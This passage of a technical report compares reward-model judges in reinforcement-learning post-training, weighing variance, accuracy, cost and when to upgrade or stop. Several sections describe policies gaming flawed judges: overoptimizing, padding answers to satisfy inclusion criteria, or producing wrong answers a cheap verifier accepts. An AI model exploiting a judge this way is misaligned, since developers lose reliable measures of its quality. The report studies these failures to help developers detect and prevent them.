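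Low variance in a judge's scores for the policy's answers slows the policy's progress without lowering its ceiling. Suppose two judges rank four answers to the Moon prompt in the correct order. The first scores them 8, 6, 4 and 2. The second gives low scores only to gibberish that the policy never writes, so it scores them 8.15, 8.10, 8.05 and 8.00. With a KL penalty of strength 1, an ideal round multiplies the odds of the best answer against the worst by $e^{6}$, or about 400, with the first judge and by $e^{0.15}$, or about 1.16, with the second. If the developer resets the reference policy after every round, it would take 40 ideal rounds with the second judge to match one with the first, but both judges lead to the same answer in the end.

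Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this. The time needed for any given gain in true quality is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3},$$

with a constant that depends on the model and the KL penalty. Reducing the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold, however accurate the judge is.

They tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models as judges and measuring the results with another reward model, the gold standard. One judge ranked every pair correctly, but its scores had a variance of 0.11. It raised the gold-standard score more slowly than judges whose scores had variances of 0.31 to 0.63, although those judges ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. In the first two passes through the data, training with one of these less accurate judges worked better than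 training directly on the gold-standard score.

After one pass, the gain in gold-standard score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative because the set of judges was small and included one that the researchers had designed to be accurate but slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. High variance isn't enough by itself. In another experiment, the policy trained with the highest-variance judge gained the most on that judge's own score, but the judge was inaccurate and the policy wasn't the best. With longer training, the gains from flawed judges levelled off sooner and could reverse.

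GRPO removes part of the problem because it rescales each group's scores, so the two judges in the Moon example would lead to identical updates. But rescaling also magnifies noise. A random error of 0.1 in each score would scramble the second judge's ranking and hardly affect the first's.

The choice of test answers also matters. One of Razin and colleagues' judges, trained only on other models' answers, ranked 76% of pairs correctly on answers of that kind but only 59% on the policy's own. Another judge, trained entirely on the policy's answers, scored 63% on other models' answers and 66% on the policy's. A standard test would favour the first judge, but the policy learned better from the second. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a test that predicts well how useful a reward model is for choosing the best of several finished answers. A reward model's usefulness for reinforcement learning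 also depended on whether it came from the same model family as the policy.

### Errors that do little harm

Some of a judge's mistakes hardly affect training, and a few help it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which answers gain probability under policy gradient methods such as GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, the policy's preference for an answer grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

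Suppose an excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and every other answer has a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.62. The preference for the mediocre answer grows at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42, about 17 times faster than the preference for the excellent one, which grows at 0.01 × 1.62. The policy can settle on the mediocre answer for a very long time. If the judge wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy would move straight towards the excellent one.

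Errors on answers the policy almost never gives, or on answers that already score below average, usually have little effect, so a developer could ignore them when assessing a judge. Shang and colleagues tried this with 13 reward models and four policies. Measures that left out errors on below-average answers usually predicted the training gain better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was still below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Even a well-designed accuracy test is therefore a weak basis for choosing a judge.

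This also limits what we can conclude from work that improves a judge without training a policy. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) had an 11-billion-parameter model insert errors into its own descriptions of images, so the better version was known in advance. For questions with short answers, they compared the model's most common answer with a different one. They then trained the model on its own correct verdicts. Over four rounds, its accuracy rose from 38% to 54% on one test of judging, with a dip in the third round, and from 50% to 54% on another. Further rounds added little, so training the judge had diminishing returns too. These tests don't show how much better a policy would be if it were trained with the improved judge.

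### Written criteria

Written criteria helped Liu and colleagues' untrained judge much more than their trained one. When gpt-oss-120b wrote criteria for each prompt, agreement rose from 41.7 to 60.9 for an ordinary Qwen3-14B. For the version already trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores, agreement rose only from 87.8 to 89.7, and the policies still overoptimized. The trained judge may already have learned most of what the criteria could provide.

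Criteria can also be incomplete, and then even a judge that applies them perfectly will reward the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify nearly 13,000 criteria. About 90% of the total weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalized unwanted content. It's easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could be misleading or bloated. Over a training run, the share of inclusion criteria satisfied rose from 28% to 43%, while the share satisfied among criteria for truth and unwanted content fell slightly, from 52% to 50%.

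Upgrading the judge from gpt-4o-mini to gpt-oss-120b reduced the loss of overall quality but didn't eliminate it. When strong models made comparisons without the criteria, the loss shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 on a seven-point scale for medical questions, and from 1.65 to 0.31 for science questions. Removing the rest would probably require changing the criteria, for example by adding penalties for false or irrelevant claims. The researchers suggest this but didn't test it.

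Partial credit is another risk with criteria. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to follow two instructions at once, where one instruction might be to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other and each earned half the reward, the model sometimes learned only the easy one. In those cases, rewarding only answers that followed both could work better. In other cases, the model learned both instructions with partial credit and failed without it, so a developer has to consider how often the model being trained already gives fully correct answers.

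### Several judges at once

Combining judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the developer keeps only the answers that all three accept. If their errors are independent, 73% of correct answers pass and 0.8% of wrong ones do. A round of filtering then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 91, compared with 4.5 for a single judge. If all three make the same mistakes, the factor is still 4.5, but judging costs three times as much.

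Judges may well share many of their mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 undeserved credits by cause and found almost the same mix for the weak judge and the strong one. Both most often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated something unstated as stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. They could still have made these mistakes on different answers, but the similarity is a reason to doubt that their errors are independent.

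Combining judges can also help when one judge gives nearly every answer the same score, because another may score the answers differently. Razin and colleagues mention this possible benefit but don't test it. In Wolf and colleagues' training runs, combining judges clearly helped only with the larger of the two judge sizes.

### Replacing or extending an answer key

An answer key, where one exists, shows how much better a perfect judge of correctness would be. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, changing only the reward. Their judge, built by their company FuturixAI on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the answer key. They calibrated these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers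 the judge rates at 80% are correct.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random scores | 72.8% |
| Same 27B model, ordinary output probabilities | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random scores rule out training alone as the cause of the gain. The calibrated judge matched the answer key, but neither policy had clearly stopped improving after 100 steps, so their ceilings could still differ. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges could be due to chance.

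The calibration step alone can't change how a judge ranks answers to one prompt, since it raises or lowers all the probabilities together. But the calibrated judge ranked the policy's answers better. When only one of eight answers was correct, it ranked that answer first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the other judge. The better ranking had a limited effect because 57% of the groups contained only correct or only wrong answers.

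The judge did worse on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, accuracy reached 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key. This gap could also be due to chance, but the judge had clearly become overconfident. It gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were.

An answer key gives no signal on questions that the policy always gets right. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) studied whether a judge could still help by ranking correct answers by quality. They selected 2,302 GSM8K questions that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly in all eight attempts, and trained the model on rankings of those answers. Before this training, its accuracy on the test questions was 67.8%.

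| Source of the ranking | After DPO | After a ranking method without DPO's pull towards the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judge (Qwen3-30B) | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| The model's own certainty | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| The model as its own judge | 69.3% | 55.4% |
| Random scores | 67.7% | 64.6% |

With DPO, the model gained 7.7 points with the strong judge but only 1.5 when it judged itself. With the other method, self-judging did more damage than random scores. The model's rankings correlated slightly negatively with the strong judge's (−0.2), so training often reinforced the worse solution. A poor judge can therefore do more harm than random scores, and how much harm it does depends on the update method.

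The strong judge wasn't always the best choice. On long sums, Hiss and colleagues got better results by favouring the answers the model was most certain of. They suggest these answers were easier for the model to learn from.

### A better verifier at a training plateau

A judge can also explain what is wrong with an answer. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) used such explanations to continue training after ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping. The policy was Qwen3-8B, trained on difficult mathematics questions with known answers.

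A model often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution, but it does so more easily when it can compare the attempt with a correct solution. The researchers therefore gave one copy of the model the reference solution and trained a second copy, without the solution, to produce the same feedback. They had the second copy write its own feedback, then trained it to match the probability the first copy assigned to each word. Training the second copy to imitate finished feedback from the first didn't work.

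They then trained the policy to solve a problem, read the verifier's feedback and try again. The reward still came from the answer key. This training improved even the policy's first attempt, made without any feedback. On the hardest problems, which the original model had failed in all 32 attempts, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. On somewhat easier ones, it rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

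An additional test shows how much of this came from the better verifier. The figures combine both groups of problems.

| Training after the plateau | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With the first half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| With the policy's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

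Training with the policy's own feedback accounted for 6.1 points of the 7.5-point gain on first attempts. The better verifier added only 1.4 points on first attempts and 3.9 points after revision. The answer key made no systematic mistakes, so the plateau wasn't an evaluator ceiling in the usual sense. Feedback probably helped the policy reach correct solutions it rarely found alone, so more of its attempts earned reward from the same answer key.

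Training also partly made up for a verifier's small size. When the original 8-billion-parameter policy revised its answers on the easier group, it reached 26.4% with a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier and 27.4% with a trained 8-billion-parameter one. A trained 1.7-billion-parameter verifier did about as well as an untrained 8-billion-parameter one. A developer with reference solutions can therefore train a small judge instead of paying to run a large one.

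### Imitating the stronger model instead

A model that would make a better judge can often write better answers too, so a developer could train the policy on those answers instead of using the model as a judge. A 2024 result from Sharma and colleagues supports this objection. Imitating GPT-4 did at least as well as training on its feedback, even though GPT-4 also judged the results. Adding GPT-4's feedback after imitation brought little or no further improvement.

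A simulated choice among 100 answers illustrated a possible reason. The teacher's answers typically ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback can reinforce only answers the student gives, and almost none of those were as good as the teacher's. Imitating the teacher moved the student straight to the teacher's level.

By the same reasoning, a judge becomes more useful when the policy more often produces answers better than the stronger model's typical answer. If one in 1,000 of the policy's answers is that good, a group of eight contains such an answer less than 1% of the time. If one in 20 is, a group of eight contains one 34% of the time, and a judge that recognizes those answers can lead the policy beyond what it would learn by imitating the stronger model.

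Imitation requires a stronger model that can do the task and permission to train on its answers. A leading laboratory may not have such a model. Imitation also doesn't help if the judge is better only at judging. A reward model returns a number, so there is no answer to copy, and a small verifier trained with reference solutions may be unable to solve the problems itself.

Sharma and colleagues also tested feedback in one fixed batch, so their result doesn't show what several rounds with new answers would achieve. Later experiments suggest that imitation can fall short even when good examples exist. In Wu and Raghunathan's work, training with feedback did slightly better than training with the first half of a reference solution. In Rajput and colleagues' work, the student model got worse when it imitated a stronger model's corrections. Neither experiment used current models to repeat Sharma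 and colleagues' comparison.

Imitation can also produce a better judge. Liu and colleagues' most effective judges were first trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and judges that learned only from its scores did worse. A developer with access to a stronger model could first train the policy to imitate that model's answers, then start using the model as a judge once the policy regularly writes answers at least as good.

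## Choosing between another round and a stronger judge

A stronger judge may choose better answers and still not be worth buying, because the same money could pay for more rounds with the old judge. A developer who has estimates of the gap-closing fraction and both ceilings can compare the two options using the fixed-share formula. The worked examples use invented numbers.

### An upgrade with a one-off price

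Suppose the budget pays for $m+k$ rounds with the old judge, whose ceiling is $C$. Buying or training a stronger judge uses up the money for $k$ of those rounds. The other $m$ rounds then have a higher ceiling, $C'$. Current quality is $Q$, each round closes a share $f$ of the gap with either judge, and $g = 1 - f$. The two plans end at

$$C - (C-Q)\,g^{m+k} \quad\text{(old judge)}, \qquad C' - (C'-Q)\,g^{m} \quad\text{(new judge)}.$$

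Writing $C'-Q$ as $(C'-C)+(C-Q)$ and collecting terms shows that upgrading wins when

$$(C'-C)(1-g^m) > (C-Q)\,g^m(1-g^k).$$

The left side is the part of the extra headroom that the policy can use in $m$ rounds. The right side is what the last $k$ rounds with the old judge would have added.

Suppose $C = 75$, $C' = 80$, $f = 0.4$ and $m = k = 2$. The choice is then between four rounds with the old judge and two with the new one.

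| Current quality | Four rounds with the old judge | Two rounds with the new judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.8 | 69.2 |
| 66 | 73.8 | 75.0 |

The two plans do equally well when current quality is 61.1. Below that, training with the old judge still improves the policy so much that giving up two rounds loses more quality than the stronger judge's higher ceiling adds.

The break-even point also depends on the budget. If the budget covers six rounds with the old judge instead of four, a policy starting at 50 would reach 73.8 with the old judge and 76.1 after four rounds with the new one. A developer who plans to keep training for a long time should therefore upgrade earlier.

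In this model, delaying the upgrade reduces its benefit. Suppose the policy at 66 has one more round with the old judge and then one with the new judge. It ends at 73.8, no better than if the developer had never upgraded. Since the judge costs the same whenever the developer buys it, and every round before the purchase has the lower ceiling, it is best to buy a worthwhile one-off upgrade immediately.

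### A stronger judge that costs more every round

Many upgrades have a running cost instead. A larger judge, or one that reasons at length, makes every round more expensive. Let a round cost $c$ with the old judge and $c'$ with the new one, counting the policy's own compute in both. The next round gains $f(C-Q)$ or $f(C'-Q)$. Dividing each gain by its cost, the new judge gives more for the money when

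$$Q > \frac{c'C - cC'}{c' - c}.$$

With $c = 1$, $c' = 3$ and the same ceilings as before, the switch comes at 72.5. At that point the old judge adds 1 point for 1 unit of money, and the new one adds 3 points for 3 units. The formula is easier to remember in terms of the distance left to the old ceiling, which at the switch is

$$C - Q = \frac{C'-C}{c'/c - 1}.$$

If the new judge doubles the cost of a round, the developer should switch once the model's distance from the old ceiling has shrunk to the amount by which the new judge raises the ceiling. If a round costs ten times as much and the ceiling rises by five points, the developer should switch only when the model is within about 0.6 points of the old ceiling.

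This rule compares only the gains from the next round, so it handles a one-off price badly. In the first example, the new judge cost as much as two rounds, so its first round costs 3 units in total. Starting from 66, that round gains 5.6 points, or 1.9 per unit, while a round with the old judge gains 3.6 points for one unit. Following the rule would mean rejecting the upgrade, even though it gives the better result over the whole budget. The inequality is the right test when the new judge has a one-off price, and the switching rule is the right test when it has a running cost.

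The judge's share of the cost matters as much as its price. If judging is a tenth of the cost of a round, a judge ten times as expensive raises the total by only 90%. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) measured how training runs divided their compute in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, using mathematics problems and roughly equal total compute. With a 3-billion-parameter policy and rewards from simple rules, the runs that earned the most reward spent about 72% of their compute on updating the policy. When a 7-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, the figure fell to about 44%, partly because the judge needed compute too.

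The extra judging made little difference to accuracy. The best policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter judge was 71.4% accurate on new problems, and the best one trained with a plain check of the final answer was 70.8%. Each was tested on 500 questions, so the 0.6-point gap could easily be due to chance. The plain check is hard to beat because it used known answers. For tasks without an answer key, a judge that requires more compute may help more.

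A developer can also lower $c'$ by sending only some answers to the expensive judge. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) describes a system in which a cheap verifier scores every answer. The system accepts or rejects the clear cases and sends the rest to a strong verifier. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) extends the idea to several cheap verifiers with different prices, using a system that learns from the strong verifier's verdicts which one to use. If the cheap judge costs 1 unit per answer, the strong judge costs 10, and a fifth of the answers go to the strong judge, judging costs an average of 3 units per answer instead of 10.

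Both papers are about checking answers as they arrive. During training, if the cheap judge confidently accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to produce more of them, because they never reach the strong judge. Sending the strong judge a random sample of the confident verdicts, as well as the uncertain ones, would reveal this.

### When the estimates are uncertain

Small errors in the scores can reverse the decision. The next table extends the earlier forecasts for a policy that scores 50, then 60, then 65, 66 or 67. The new judge's ceiling is always five points above the old one.

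| Latest score | Estimated $f$ | Estimated old ceiling | Four rounds with the old judge | Two rounds with the new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.5 | 70 | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| 66 | 0.4 | 75 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| 67 | 0.3 | 83.3 | 79.4 | 77.9 |

If the latest score were one point higher, the comparison would favor another round over the upgrade. The usual error is about two points, so these scores can't show which option is better, and the developer needs direct evidence about the two judges.

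The new judge's ceiling, $C'$, is even harder to estimate because no policy has trained against that judge yet. For the policy at 66, upgrading beats four more rounds with the old judge only if $C'$ is above 78.2. Suppose $C'$ is equally likely to be 75 or 85. The average result of upgrading is still 75.0, since the final score rises linearly with $C'$, but half the time the policy ends at 71.8, two points below what it would have reached with the old judge. A trial that revealed $C'$ in advance would raise the average result to 76.0, so it would be worth running if it lowered the final score by less than about one point.

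A judge's price doesn't predict $C'$ well. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) trained Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of judges that all applied the same written criteria. Three leading models that took no part in training then graded the policies. The table shows some results for an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. The prices are for grading one small fixed set of answers. Agreement with the three leading models is an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

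| Judge used in training | Price | Agreement | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | $0.005 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.018 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.031 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B (the policy's own starting model) | $0.032 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.091 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0.187 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

Switching the judge from Gemma 4 26B to Grok 4.20 multiplied the price by ten and raised the score by 0.01. On the hardest questions, the policy trained with Grok scored 0.02 lower. Switching from gpt-oss-20b to Gemma 4 26B cost very little and raised the score by 0.08, even though Gemma agreed less often with the leading models. The researchers didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, so gaps of a few hundredths may be due to chance. The collapse with Qwen3 8B is too large to be chance,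 and they couldn't explain it.

They never used the leading models as judges in training because it cost too much. At the recorded prices, judging the 96,000 answers in a training run would cost about $43 with Gemma 4 26B and $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6. It is unknown whether Claude would have raised the ceiling enough to justify the extra expense. Before paying for such a judge, a developer should try a few cheap ones.

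### When the new judge teaches more slowly

Changing the judge can also change the share of the gap closed per round. If that share becomes $f'$, with $g' = 1-f'$, the new plan ends at $C' - (C'-Q)\,g'^{\,m}$. A judge with a higher ceiling that closes less of the gap per round is better suited to a long run. Suppose the policy is at 66 and the new judge closes only 25% of the gap per round instead of 40%. Two rounds with the new judge reach 72.1, compared with 73.8 for four rounds with the old one. With a budget of six old rounds, the upgrade is again better, reaching 75.6 compared with 74.6 for the old judge.

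In the switching rule, a slower judge has the same effect as a more expensive one, so the developer can multiply $c'$ by $f/f'$ and use the formula as before. If $f$ is 40% and $f'$ is 25%, a judge that triples the cost of a round counts as one that multiplies it by 4.8, and the switch moves from 72.5 to 73.7.

Liu and colleagues saw signs of such a trade-off with their 1.7-billion-parameter judges. Policies reached a higher peak with the judge that reasoned before scoring, but improved faster with the one that scored immediately. The speed difference was measured by the training judges' own scores, so it may not hold for true quality, but it means a short trial could favour the wrong judge.

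### When quality is already falling

Once true quality starts to fall, the best model the developer can get with the old judge is the best checkpoint already saved. The developer must then choose between keeping that checkpoint and paying for a better judge.

Suppose quality peaked at 72 and has dropped to 70. Two rounds with the new judge would bring the policy to 77.1 if training starts from the peak checkpoint, or 76.4 if it starts from the current one. The real difference is probably larger, because overoptimized policies often lose variety, and Wolf and colleagues' policies rarely recovered. Starting from the peak checkpoint is therefore safer. More training is worthwhile only if a gain of about five points justifies the price of the judge and two rounds.

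To tell a real fall in quality from noise, *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a run after two consecutive falls in an outside evaluation and keeping the best checkpoint. In the paper's simulation of a shared computing cluster, quality eventually fell in 60% of the reinforcement learning runs. The rule caught 99% of those runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. An alternative rule, which stopped runs when the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes) levelled off, caught only 38% of the failing runs and stopped 25% of the healthy ones.

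The simulated curves had a clear peak and little noise, so real runs will be harder to interpret. If quality is flat and each score has an independent error, three scores in a row will show two falls one time in six. Mistaking those falls for a real decline does little harm, because quality had already stopped improving.

How often the developer evaluates matters more. The rule saved 24% of the planned compute when the simulated platform evaluated after every 5% of a run, but less than 1% when the platform evaluated after every 30%. A developer with large rounds should also evaluate within each round, because waiting for two bad rounds could waste most of the budget.

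### Does it matter when outside help arrives?

The model implies that a one-off upgrade should come early. Sun and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained two small models for ten epochs on selected answers that the models had written, and replaced some of those answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. They compared making all the replacements in the first epoch, spreading them equally across all ten, and making them all in the eighth. Each replacement stayed in place for the remaining epochs. The table gives accuracy on the training questions.

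| Model and questions | Own answers only | Early | Evenly | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 45.1% | 46.3% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 49.2% | 53.5% | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.2% |

The timing of the outside data changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points. Averaged over the three schedules, the gain over training on the model's own answers ranged from −0.8 to +3.4 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that outside data can be added at any stage with little effect on the result, and they also derive this from their theory. But the derivation assumes that only a small share of the outside data is added in any one epoch, and the early and late schedules add all of it at once.

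On MATH, where the outside answers helped, delivering them late brought Llama half the improvement of delivering them early, and Phi about 60% of it. The fixed-share formula gives a similar figure. If each epoch closes 22% of the gap, as Sun and colleagues estimated for another small model, three epochs with a higher ceiling bring 57% of the benefit of ten. The uncertainties are as large as 0.9 points, so the agreement could be partly luck, but these data don't show that waiting does no harm.

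DeepSeek-V3 supplied answers rather than scores in this experiment, so it tests imitation and doesn't directly test upgrading a judge. DeepSeek-V3's own accuracy probably explains where it helped. It solved 60% of the MATH problems, far more than either small model, but its 91% on GSM8K was barely above what they reached without it.

The experiment also shows that the size of a gain is hard to predict. Sun and colleagues measured how much the outside answers changed the accuracy of the selected answers at the start. The sign of that change matched the sign of the final gain in all four cases, but a larger change did not always lead to a larger gain. For Phi on MATH, the selected answers improved by 5.9 points and the policy gained 1.2, while for Llama they improved by 1.0 and the policy gained 3.4.

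### Letting the rewards trigger the switch

Some systems make this kind of decision automatically during training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes RACE, a method that alternates between training the policy and improving the criteria used to judge it. The same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model acts as the policy and improves the criteria, while a fixed 1.7-billion-parameter model applies them.

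RACE detects when scores no longer separate the answers. It counts a group of eight answers to a prompt as saturated if their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a high average and a standard deviation of at most 0.06. When a running average of the share of saturated groups reaches a threshold, initially 40%, training switches from the policy to the criteria. It switches back when the criteria stop improving. RACE adjusts the thresholds during training to keep the policy phases near 25 steps and the criteria phases near 12.

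RACE also distinguishes two causes of nearly equal scores. If the answers in a group are nearly identical, it discards the group. If the answers differ but their scores barely do, the criteria are probably the problem, so it saves the highest- and lowest-scored answers. It then rewards new criteria for widening the gap between those two answers' scores.

The researchers compared RACE with other methods after 500 policy updates each. The scores are averages over eight tests, which include mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

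| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 63.5 |
| Criteria written by GPT-4.1, without updates | 71.0 |
| EvoLM, which alternates every 50 steps | 71.3 |
| RACE with fixed alternation every 50 steps | 71.3 |
| RACE with fixed thresholds | 72.1 |
| RACE | 73.0 |

RACE beat EvoLM on all eight tests with 200 updates to the criteria, compared with EvoLM's 500. Replacing the trigger with a fixed schedule removed the whole advantage, which is good evidence that the timing of the switch mattered. But the method is sensitive to its settings, and the average fell to 71.4 with shorter target phases or a lower target for the share of groups to discard. The RACE scores come from three runs, and the baselines come from earlier reports.

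Each update to the criteria takes 1,024 judge calls, twice as many as a policy update, so about 44% of all judge calls went into improving the criteria.

RACE refreshes the judge's criteria without upgrading the judge. It orders the saved pairs by the same small model's earlier scores. If that model preferred the worse answer, training rewards new criteria that favor it more strongly. A saturation trigger can therefore detect that the scores have stopped being informative, but not whether the answers are all good or all share a mistake the judge accepts. Even with RACE, all eight answers received identical scores in about a quarter of groups, and in 95% of those groups the shared score was at least 0.8.

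### What a fixed budget has bought

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used real prices to compare what the same amount of money buys in human and AI preference data. For the AI data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote pairs of answers, and Qwen3-32B chose the better one by majority vote over 32 judgments. The researchers then trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters each, using fine-tuning followed by DPO.

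Nearly all the money went into judging. For the helpfulness data, writing the conversations cost $15.56 and judging them cost $1,052.67. For the summaries, writing cost $12.64 and judging cost $2,111.78. A finished pair cost one or two cents, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human label.

The 32 votes may have been a poor use of that money. On the helpfulness data, a single vote matched the majority 92% of the time on average, so most of the votes were redundant. Extra votes reduce random errors and the effect of the order in which the answers appear, but they don't correct errors the judge makes consistently. For about the same cost, the researchers could have taken four votes from a judge eight times as expensive. They didn't test this, but a developer who already pays for many votes could try it without increasing the budget.

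With AI data, most of the improvement in every model came within the first few hundred dollars. Raising the budget to $1,000 added little, and the helpfulness win rate of one model, Olmo-3-7B, fell from 87.6% to 79.4%. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at $13,000, where it beat the best AI result for two of the three models. It was still behind on summaries at that price. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best win rates on summaries were 59% with human data and 72% with AI data.

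The switching rule leads to a similar conclusion. A human label costs about 130 times as much as an AI one. Even if human labels raised the ceiling by five points, switching to them would be justified under the rule only once the model was within 0.04 points of the AI judge's ceiling, when gains have in practice stopped. The rule applies only roughly here, because the human data also contained different prompts and answers, and the researchers trained on one batch instead of in rounds.

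Spending more on labels doesn't guarantee a higher performance ceiling. At some budgets, models trained on one human dataset, with preferences inferred from Reddit votes, performed worse than before training. Splitting $13,000 between human and AI data gave worse average results than using the better source alone in nearly every case.

The study also found an easily measured warning sign, the share of answers that stop mid-sentence. For Olmo-3-7B, this share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% as the win rate fell. A sharp rise is a good reason to run a full evaluation. A steady share doesn't rule out a problem, and the measure is useless if the training examples often end without a full stop.

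### A procedure for each round

Before the first round, the developer should set aside prompts that will never be used for training and choose something outside the training loop to grade the answers, such as an answer key or human raters. A strong model can grade them only if it neither produces the rewards nor supplies the judge's training labels. Human raters need checking too, because they can disagree often. When two members of Banerjee and colleagues' team compared 50 pairs of summaries, they agreed on only 60% of them.

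After each round, the developer saves the policy and takes four measurements:

- **Outside quality.** The score on the reserved prompts, with its margin of error.
- **Choice of answers.** How good the answers are, by the outside standard, when the current judge or the candidate judge picks the best of eight.
- **Accuracy over time.** How often the current judge ranks labelled pairs correctly, both for the original policy's answers and for the latest ones.
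- **Signals from the loop.** The share of prompts on which all answers get nearly the same score, and how varied those answers are. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also recommends tracking disagreement between verifiers and looking for answers with unusually high rewards that do badly on independent checks.

The first three measurements need outside labels. The signals in the last group take almost no resources to collect, so the developer can watch them continuously and run the other measurements early if the signals change sharply.

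The readings then lead to a decision, in this order:

1. If outside quality has fallen by more than its margin of error, or twice in a row, stop the run and return to the best checkpoint. Don't run another round with the same judge. Continue with step 3 to see whether a different one is worth paying for.
2. If outside quality is still rising, run another round, unless the inequality or the switching rule favours an upgrade across the plausible range of both ceilings.
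3. If quality is flat or falling, look at the choice of answers. If the current judge already picks much better answers than the policy's average, first rule out overoptimization, then repair the update or change the prompts. If neither judge can improve on the average, look for more varied answers or a different candidate judge.
4. If the judge has become less accurate on the latest answers but is still accurate on the original ones, refresh it with new outside labels. This is usually cheaper than an upgrade.
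5. If the judge also makes mistakes on the original answers, and the candidate picks clearly better ones, test the upgrade. Run one round from the same checkpoint with each judge, spend the same amount on both, and compare the results by the outside standard. A difference as small as the 1.2 points in the first example would take about 10,000 prompts to detect reliably, so a tie in a small trial doesn't mean that the judges have the same ceiling.
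6. Divide the cost of each remaining option by the number of points it should add. If even the cheapest point costs more than it is worth, stop and keep the best checkpoint.
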